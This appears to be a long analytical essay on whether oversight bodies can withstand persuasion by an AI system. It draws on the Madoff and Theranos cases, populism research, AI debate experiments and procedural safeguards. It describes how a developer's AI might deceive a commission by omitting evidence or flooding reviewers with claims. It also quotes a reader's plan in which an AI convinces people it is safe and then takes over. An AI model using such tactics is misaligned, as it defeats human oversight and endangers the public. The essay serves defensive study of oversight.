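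Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. When he confessed in December 2008, people estimated its size at $50 billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, explains what went wrong, based on his office's search of about 3.7 million emails and interviews with 122 people.

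The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, who sent versions of it to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations related to Madoff's investment business, but never checked with an independent third party that he was making the trades he reported.

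Madoff dealt with many of the examiners himself and spent hours a day with them. He told them stories, dropped names and said he was on the shortlist to be the next chairman of the SEC. When they asked for documents he didn't want to give them, he became aggressive. He also encouraged them to look for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders), which kept them away from the real fraud. Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled* reports that a senior examiner reminded a junior one that Madoff was powerful and well connected.

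The examiners often caught Madoff contradicting himself, but they asked him to explain and accepted what he told them. The Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized* reports that in May 2006 he attributed his remarkable returns to his "gut feel" for when the market would rise or fall. In one examination, the staff drafted a letter asking an industry body for independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought reviewing the reply would take too long. Kotz told the senators that there would have been very little to review, since Madoff wasn't trading. When Kotz's office compared customers' statements with the records of the company that cleared trades, the discrepancy was immediately obvious.

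The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that money or personal ties to Madoff had influenced the SEC's work. His reputation, false records and way with examiners were enough. Of all these cases, his is the closest to what a developer's AI system might do to a commission, and it is evidence that an overseer can fail for 16 years against a human persuader. But the staff never sent a letter that someone other than Madoff would have answered, and his charm would not have helped him there.

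### The Theranos board

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. According to John Carreyrou, the reporter who later exposed the company, two executives warned the board in 2008 that her sales forecasts were badly exaggerated. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive and called her in to tell her, but she talked them out of it over about two hours. Both executives soon lost their jobs.

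In one of the clearest examples of a persuader overturning a collective decision, Elizabeth Holmes needed only a single meeting to talk the Theranos board out of its decision to remove her as chief executive. She admitted faults and promised to change, and the directors wanted the company to succeed and had no independent way to find out whether its technology worked. By 2014 the board included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, but few people who knew much about blood tests. Holmes by then held more than 99 per cent of the shareholders' votes, so the directors could hardly have removed her.

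Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos, told him in 2014 that the company was hiding problems with its tests, but Shultz believed Holmes. Tyler and other former employees then spoke to Carreyrou, whose first article appeared in the Wall Street Journal in October 2015, more than seven years after the directors first decided to replace Holmes. Another former employee, Erika Cheung, had written to the regulator of medical laboratories in September, and its inspectors found serious failures.

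### Who broke the spell

The table compares the eight cases. Times run from the decision or the first serious warning.

| Case | What the persuaders had besides words | What ended it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mytilene | Public anger | A second vote | About a day |
| Sicily | Egesta's faked wealth | Military defeat | About two years |
| Long | Jobs to give, money, a mass following | Assassination | Six years |
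| Enabling Act | Arrests and stormtroopers | Defeat in war | 12 years |
| Court plan | The presidency and a large Senate majority | Opposition in the Senate | Five and a half months |
| McCarthy | A Senate seat, then a subcommittee | Televised hearings and a Senate vote | Nearly five years |
| Madoff | Reputation and false records | Investors asking for their money | 16 years |
| Theranos | Famous directors, then voting control | Former employees, a reporter and inspectors | Seven years |

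The two quick corrections came from open debates in which known opponents could argue back and the persuader couldn't punish them for it. Open debate isn't enough when everyone relies on the same false evidence, as in the Athenian debate over Sicily. The people responsible for checking Madoff and Theranos didn't end either deception. Madoff confessed after investors who needed cash in the financial crisis asked to withdraw billions of dollars he didn't have.

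In both cases, insiders noticed the problem but lacked the authority to act on it. Junior SEC staff wanted to keep examining Madoff, but their supervisors told them the matter was outside the scope of the examination or that it was time to move on to the next firm. Laboratory staff at Theranos knew about the failures, but most of what the directors knew came from Holmes.

Those with authority also had reasons not to look too closely. The SEC counted how many examinations it completed, which discouraged long ones. Two of its offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other, and one team learned of the other's examination from Madoff himself. Kotz said the examiners were embarrassed, and that it is hard to press someone who seems to know more than you do. The SEC's enforcement staff discounted Markopolos because he was an outsider and had mentioned a reward. But the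 reward could have been for exposing front-running, which he thought unlikely, rather than the Ponzi scheme. According to Cooley, one of the two main examiners on one team was later promoted based on his work on Madoff.

These cases partly support the view that societies push back. Nearly all these people met resistance, but usually after years of damage and from outside the body that was supposed to stop them. A commission overseeing AI developers might also have to wait for a former employee or a reporter to expose the deception, and if the developer's AI system is doing the deceiving, there may be no employee who knows about it.

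### How often populist leaders fall

Famous cases don't show how often demagogues and swindlers succeed. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) covers the 1,482 leaders of 60 countries between 1900 and 2020. It counts leaders as populist if they built their politics around a struggle between "the people" and "the elites" and claimed that they alone represented the people. Only 51 leaders, or 3.4 per cent, met this definition.

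Those 51 populist leaders spent an average of eight years in power over their careers, compared with four for other leaders, and 31 per cent returned for at least one more spell, compared with 16 per cent of other leaders. By the end of 2020, 58 of their spells in office had ended, only 20 of them through an election or a term limit. Impeachment or a military takeover ended 18, resignation 15 and death five. Impeachment, which had failed against Long, removed only three leaders: Fernando Collor in Brazil, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Joseph Estrada in the Philippines. That is about one in 20 of the spells that had ended, although legislatures may also have pushed some of the other leaders into resigning.

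Populist leaders also tend to weaken the institutions that could stop them. In *Populists in Power*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2024) compared each country that had a populist leader with a weighted mix of countries that had none and had developed similarly until the populist took office. Under populists, courts became less able to restrain the government, elections became less free and fair, and the press became less free. The leader seems to persuade voters first, then use the powers of office against the courts and the press. This pattern fits an AI working through a human leader better than an AI persuading judges directly.

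The figures are limited evidence about persuasion. Funke and colleagues classified leaders by what they talked about rather than how persuasive they were, so Ronald Reagan and Tony Blair don't count as populists. They also relied on 770 academic works and treated any leader who didn't appear in them as non-populist. Scholars probably write less about a populist who lasts three months than about one who lasts 15 years, which would make populists look more durable than they are. On the other hand, the averages include leaders who were still in office in 2020, so their full time in power isn't counted.

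Societies have a mixed record of recovering from democratic backsliding, in which elected governments gradually dismantle the limits on their power. *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) found that most democracies avoid a serious decline, but only about one in five democracies avoids a complete breakdown once a decline begins. Democracies with strong judicial constraints on the government do better, but those constraints are among the things populists weaken. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of all declines since 1900, in democracies and other regimes, later turned around. These recoveries often came after the checks had already failed.

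### The cases nobody can count

Histories leave out manipulators who failed early and were forgotten, and those who were never found out. Suppose 1,000 people try to deceive an overseer. The overseer sees through 900 immediately, 60 succeed but are caught years later, and 40 are never caught. A historian who knows only about the 60 would conclude that manipulators usually succeed at first and are always caught eventually. In this example, only one in ten succeeded, and 40 per cent of those were never caught.

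Leaving out the failures makes persuasion look more powerful than it is. William Jennings Bryan, one of the great American orators, ran for president as a populist in 1896 and lost, so he isn't among the 51 leaders. Many less gifted speakers were never even nominated. Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte are well known because they succeeded, so *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* can't use them to estimate how often an AI's chosen candidate would succeed.

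Leaving out undetected cases makes institutions look stronger than they are. A list of financial frauds made in 2007 would have omitted Madoff, and the SEC's examinations of his firm would have looked like evidence of his honesty. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds in large American companies are detected in normal times. The estimate is based on frauds that came to light after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, when its former clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny.

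That estimate covers one kind of misconduct in one country, and nobody has a similar one for officials who have been misled. Such an estimate would probably be harder to make, because a fraud leaves false accounts that a new auditor can find, whereas a regulator who has been talked out of an investigation may leave only a closed file and a plausible reason for closing it.

The missing cases also affect how long deception seems to last. Everyone in the table was eventually stopped or exposed, so the table leaves out any deception that is still going on. Sixteen years may be long only in comparison with other frauds that were discovered.

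### What an AI would have and lack

An AI system could do some things these people couldn't. Earl Long had to work on one person at a time, while an AI could talk to all 39 senators, their staff and their families on the same evening. Madoff could charm only the examiners in the room, and he kept contradicting himself. An AI could remember everything it had told each examiner, so it might contradict itself less. It also wouldn't get discouraged. Smith reports that on the night the House impeached him, Huey Long wandered Baton Rouge trying to provoke someone into shooting him. And an AI could wait for its chance without hardship, whereas Lenin endured years of failure and exile before his came.

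But *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes AI's present advantage over people as being in text-based persuasion, and most of the people in these cases had much more than words. An AI acting for itself has no state jobs to offer 15 senators, and no party or bodyguards. It can't arrest deputies, summon witnesses or campaign under its own name against a senator who criticises it. It may also leave a complete record of what it said, which Madoff's hours of conversation did not. If people become suspicious of an AI in time, they can switch it off, whereas McCarthy's colleagues had to wait for enough votes.

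Someone who already holds power could supply what the AI lacks. A president has a party, patronage and an army, and could use the AI to lobby every wavering legislator at once. With such help, Roosevelt might have come closer to winning the Senate, although the Chief Justice's letter would still have shown that the Court was up to date with its work. A company can't arrest anyone, but it has money and lobbyists. In a case about its own AI system, it also controls much of the evidence, as Madoff did when he was investigated.

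An AI without such an owner would have to find allies, but it might not need to control them for long. In the comments on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one reader asked what an AI would do with political power if it still needed people to keep civilisation running. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots that could do the work, and then take over. For this plan to work, the bodies overseeing the AI would only have to keep accepting its explanations, as Madoff's examiners accepted his for years, until it no longer depended on people. It wouldn't need to rule a country as Hitler or Lenin did.

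## Rival persuaders and procedural safeguards

Suppose the developer persuades two of the six commissioners to change sides, and the system keeps running. Premise 5 is that this decision stands long enough to matter. It may not, because patients' groups can argue against it, a former employee can reveal what the brief left out, and a court or a later vote can reverse it. The same people can also act before the vote and stop the developer from winning it.

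### When rivalry brings out the truth

In counter-persuasion, a rival argues the opposing side to the same audience. Courts have long relied on it, and economists have worked out when it informs the decision-maker.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered parties who can withhold facts but can't get away with lying, because the decision-maker can verify what they tell her. A single party may then be enough to inform her if she is shrewd and knows which facts matter and what the party wants, because she can treat silence as bad news. If a commissioner knows that the developer must have tested whether its system exceeds its authority, but finds no results in the brief, she can assume that they were poor. A commissioner who has never heard of such tests can't infer anything from the missing results. Milgrom and Roberts found that adding a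 rival generally isn't enough to protect a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can be if the parties' interests are opposed enough, since someone then gains from disclosing each fact.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) model parties who choose which tests to run, with public results. They show that competition is guaranteed to reveal at least as much information as collusion would if and only if each party, whatever the others reveal, can bring about on its own any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together.

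In their example of what happens otherwise, two drug companies can each reveal only how well their own drug works for each customer. Each drug works well for one customer in five. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that will probably work well for them. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25 per cent of customers. If both reveal everything, each sells to 34 per cent. But if only one reveals its results, it sells to 20 per cent and its rival sells to 40 per cent. Each company therefore does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, and customers learn nothing. If each could also test its rival's drug, it would publish the bad results, and customers would learn how well both drugs work for them.

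The commission's case doesn't meet this condition, because only the developer has the internal trial. Letting patients' groups run their own tests on the system would do more to meet it than giving them better speakers. Even then, the guarantee would be limited, because competition won't reveal a weakness that all AI companies' systems share if every company prefers to keep quiet about it. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that tests cost nothing and that no party can drown out another with useless messages, which AI makes very easy to produce.

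They also warn that parties who act in turn may all stay silent, because each fears what its own disclosure would provoke. *Competition in Persuasion*, a laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, found that two competing senders who acted in turn revealed more in total than a single sender did, so silence is not inevitable, at least in a simple game.

In experiments with political arguments, quality and timing both mattered. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that a strong argument beat a weak one even when people encountered the weak one more often. They later found that when opposing messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A patients' group that answers the developer in March may have little influence left by a vote in May. If the developer's AI system speaks last, the group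 needs a chance to reply before the vote.

### AI debates before human judges

In 2018 AI safety researchers proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows less than either. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. Researchers usually test this by comparing debate with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, much as a developer might brief a commissioner with no opponent present.

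*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested judges who answered questions about stories they could not read. They were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between people and 74 per cent after hearing one human adviser. Dishonest human advisers fooled them 40 per cent of the time. Judges did no better with AI debaters (78 per cent) than with a single AI adviser (80 per cent), partly because the models of the time chose their evidence badly.

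*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) explains that a judge who hears from only one adviser and sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it. The commissioners who read the developer's brief have the same problem. A rival could quote the missing trial, but only if it had access to the trial and the skill to see its importance. In that study, most wrong verdicts after debates happened because the debater on the correct side argued poorly, often overlooking a quotation that would have settled the question.

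More recent AI debaters have helped human judges modestly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent after a debate and fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent after consulting a single AI adviser. A single adviser could therefore make reasonably well-informed people less accurate than they would be with no advice.

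In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. Roughly equal numbers began with correct and incorrect general beliefs about the subject. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

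The improvement is encouraging, but guessing would have produced 50 per cent. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, so the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. On that evidence alone, the judges may have done no better than chance after the debate.

Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues counted each judge's answer as a vote within a small group, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, or to 65.3 per cent with votes weighted by confidence. Discussion after the debate added nothing. The judges in each group had read the same debate, so they had no private facts to pool, unlike the groups in the hidden-profile experiment. The commission might do best to let members discuss what each has found independently, then vote before they start to agree out of politeness.

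Presentation can also sway the judges of a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style designed to exploit a common bias, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have less effect. But a developer that could try thousands of versions would also select the ones that worked.

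### Unequal, overwhelmed or supplied by the same company

Rivalry protects the commission less if the developer has much better AI than its critics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the most capable systems may go to those who already have the most resources, such as large companies, campaigns and states. They also say that cheap AI could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. But even with an excellent model, a patients' group that lacks test results can only argue from what the developer has published.

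An AI system can also make more claims than anyone has time to check. In experiments, AI made about 37 claims in a typical conversation. If each claim takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes over six hours. If the developer's system holds a different conversation with each of nine commissioners, its critics have about 330 claims to check, which is more than a week's full-time work, and they must first find out what it told each commissioner.

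The commission could check a random sample instead. If 5 per cent of the claims are false, a sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one. Heavy penalties for false claims would then make a long submission riskier for the developer than a short one. Limits on length and speed would be more direct, since the AI lost its lead over trained debaters when researchers held it to a human pace. However, neither measure would reveal omissions, and a page limit would give the developer a plausible excuse to leave out the trial.

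Rivalry can fail as a safeguard even when both sides have equally good AI, because the same company may supply both. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. In the commission's case, patients' groups might be renting their AI from the developer they oppose. Without refusing to help them, the model could write a competent brief that leaves out the question of whether the system exceeds its authority, and the groups wouldn't know it was missing.

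Hackenburg and colleagues raise this as a possibility but did not observe it. The patients' groups could look for it by having models from several suppliers argue against the developer's brief and comparing the objections. If the objections from three models regularly mention unauthorised actions and those from the developer's model never do, the omission is suspicious. This check would fail if all the suppliers had the same interest, as they might in a case about regulating AI. Supplier control can also protect an audience, since some models in the conspiracy experiments mostly refused to spread falsehoods. A rule that forced every model to argue for anything would remove that protection.

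### Labels and warnings

A simpler idea is to tell people when an AI wrote a message. Such labels are honest, and people may have a right to them, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research has not found labelled messages to be less persuasive. A label identifies the writer without giving the reader a reason to doubt the argument.

Warnings about motive seem to work better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an AI that argued against their views, some participants read that AI models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by about 48 per cent. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. The warning did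 not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

In absolute terms, the average reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale, and the study has not yet been peer reviewed. Orchinik and Rand also don't settle whether such warnings make people resist accurate AI as much as manipulative AI. If the warnings do, giving them to the commissioners would weaken both the patients' case and the developer's.

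Training people may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model going through its own training. This lowered the odds of an AI later persuading them by 42 per cent, enough to reduce a 50 per cent persuasion rate to about 37 per cent. The result was barely statistically significant, and one of the three situations was choosing a hotel, which is very different from regulating a dangerous system.

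A commissioner reading the developer's brief already knows that it comes from an advocate, so a warning would probably add little. A warning about her own AI assistant would be more useful, because she is used to treating it as neutral.

### What procedures can block

Most oversight bodies already have procedures that limit outside influence, though these were designed to counter bribery, factions and haste. The table shows what each procedure could do against an AI persuader.

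| Safeguard | Route it closes or narrows | Cost or new weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records of contacts and limits on private ones | Tailored briefings that no rival can answer | Members lose frank advice |
| Lobbying disclosure | Advocacy through hidden clients or front groups | Paperwork, which weighs most on small groups |
| Jury-style isolation | Contact outside the hearing | Keeps out corrections too, and can't last for years |
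| Staggered terms | One campaign that wins a lasting majority | Captured members also stay longer |
| Delay and a second vote | Effects that fade and decisions made in anger | Harm may continue in the meantime |
| Supermajority | Narrow wins for the action that needs the extra votes | Fewer members can block that action |
| Secret ballot | Bribes, threats and trades that depend on checking the vote | The public can't check it either |
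| Independent staff | Dependence on the developer's account | Salaries, and a new set of people to persuade |
| Appeal to another body | Mistakes peculiar to the commission | Delay, and the same evidence may mislead both |

Rules on contact need to cover AI assistants. If a register lists the developer's lobbyists but leaves out a commissioner's exchanges with the developer's model, it could omit her longest conversation about the case. Lobbying disclosure laws may have a similar gap. US federal law defines a lobbyist as an individual paid by a client, so it doesn't clearly cover conversations between officials and software.

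Delaying the binding vote works well only if contact with members is limited. If the developer's system has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each member, the developer blocks suspension 58 per cent of the time. That falls to 22 per cent if the binding vote comes a month later and half of those persuaded have returned to their original view. But if the system can talk to members again the night before the vote, the delay has no effect. The system also keeps running during the delay unless the law suspends it until the second vote.

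A supermajority rule protects the public only if it applies to the dangerous choice and not to the action that would stop it, as it did in Huey Long's trial. If the developer needed six of the nine votes to keep its system running, it would have to persuade three of the six members who oppose it, and its chance of success would fall from 58 to 26 per cent. However, four members could then shut down a safe system, and a competitor might try to persuade four members to do so.

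Staggered terms take longer to have an effect. If members serve for six years and three seats come up every two years, a persuader has to keep winning over new members. Staggered terms protect US commissions less than they used to, because the president can now dismiss commissioners.

Independent staff are most useful when they can get evidence from someone other than the developer. Madoff's examiners were independent, but they asked him to explain his own contradictions. The commission's staff would need the power to run tests, demand complete records and talk to the developer's engineers without their managers present.

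An appeal brings in new people but not necessarily new facts. Caputo observes that courts reviewing American agencies often ask whether a decision was plausible, not whether it was correct. In complicated cases, judges may simply trust the agency. During deliberations over a 1984 case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The Supreme Court deferred to an agency's reading of the law in the case about Barbara Smiley's late fees, but in 2024 it stopped requiring judges to do so. That change would do little for the patients, because whether an AI system is safe is mainly a question of fact.

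Caputo suggests that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. This dossier would at least show an appeal court that all nine commissioners had used assistants built on the same model. To find the omitted trial, the court would also need the power to order evidence that the commission never saw.

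### Open records and secret votes

Openness and secrecy protect against different kinds of pressure. If the commission publishes every contact and every vote, rivals can respond to what the developer told commissioners, and researchers can look for patterns in the commissioners' decisions. But someone who has bribed or threatened a commissioner can also check how she voted. A secret ballot prevents that check, which makes her promise worthless to whoever bribed her. It does nothing against persuasion, because a commissioner who has sincerely changed her mind will vote the developer's way in private too.

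Published records also help a persuader study its targets. The UK's AISI withholds most of the transcripts from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments from outsiders, partly because transcripts labelled with how far each person's opinion moved could help train more persuasive models. A complete public archive of commissioners' questions, doubts and votes would give the developer similar data on the people it most wants to persuade.

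The commission could publish everything the parties submit as soon as it arrives, so that rivals can respond. It could keep members' drafts, questions to AI assistants and tentative views confidential until the decision, while an independent auditor inspects the assistants' logs. Whether to publish individual votes afterwards depends on who is likely to pressure members. Openness protects better against an AI system acting alone, but the case for secrecy is stronger when a president or a rich company can reward and punish members.

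### Laws and company policies

The most direct legal ban is in the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

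The ban could cover an AI system that deceived a commissioner, because the harm may fall on other people, such as patients. But a regulator would have to prove that the technique was manipulative and that it changed her decision. This would be hard, because the developer's brief contains sixty true claims and the commissioner will probably insist that she made up her own mind.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling severe risks from its models, listed persuasion among the dangers the company would measure before releasing a model. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. It said it would instead use measures including rules on how its models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The lobbying restriction is directly relevant to the commission's case, but it applies to customers and would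 not stop the company whose system is under review from using its own model to argue for that system.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets thresholds at which a model's abilities call for extra precautions. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. This is closer to the danger facing oversight bodies than a test of average persuasiveness is. But the company itself decides when a model has crossed the threshold, and it can rewrite the policy.

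### Who guards the safeguards

All these safeguards depend on people who can themselves be persuaded. If an AI system can win over commissioners, it can presumably win over the staff who brief them, the auditors who check the staff and the judges who hear the appeal. Adding another safeguard would then only give the system more people to persuade.

The objection overlooks how many people the developer must persuade. It needs only a majority to win a vote, but it needs everyone who knows about the omitted trial to stay silent to keep it secret. If ten employees know, and the developer's system has an independent 30 per cent chance of persuading each of them to stay silent, it will persuade all ten about six times in a million. Even with a 90 per cent chance for each, it will persuade all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Safeguards that let one unconvinced person raise the alarm are therefore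 much harder to defeat than safeguards that add another committee. They still depend on someone acting on the alarm, though. Markopolos doubted Madoff for years, but the SEC didn't act on what he told it.

Rules that take effect without a new decision also help. If permission to run the system expires on a fixed date, the developer has to win a renewal or get the law changed. Making the commissioners unsure is not enough to keep the system running. An official could still be talked into ignoring the date, but outsiders can spot a missed deadline much more easily than a subtle misreading of sixty claims.

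The objection is stronger when one argument works on all the guards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) similarly argues that when judges evaluate AI debates during training, their random mistakes should average out, but systematic ones, such as those from a shared bias, do not. The commission would therefore do better with fewer guards, provided they have different evidence, suppliers and interests, and some would gain from proving the commission wrong.

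AI reviewers could help because they don't get tired or hope for a job at the developer, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results when weaker models judged the debates. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, which could be chance. When they gave some judges false beliefs to start with and made panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Discussion raised it from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven that mixed models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models as legal decision-makers, suggests one reason for such differences: a model can be won over by the stronger of two arguments only if it can tell which is stronger. An AI reviewer therefore has to be good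 enough to follow the dispute, and the commission has to get it from someone other than the developer.

The strength of the objection depends on how skilled the persuader is. If it beats expert humans but still fails with many people, a varied group of guards has a good chance of including someone it can't convince. If it could move almost anyone to almost any view, no arrangement of people would be reliable, and the only protection would be to keep it from talking to them. The commission would have to impose that limit before the first conversation, because afterwards its members might no longer see the need for it.
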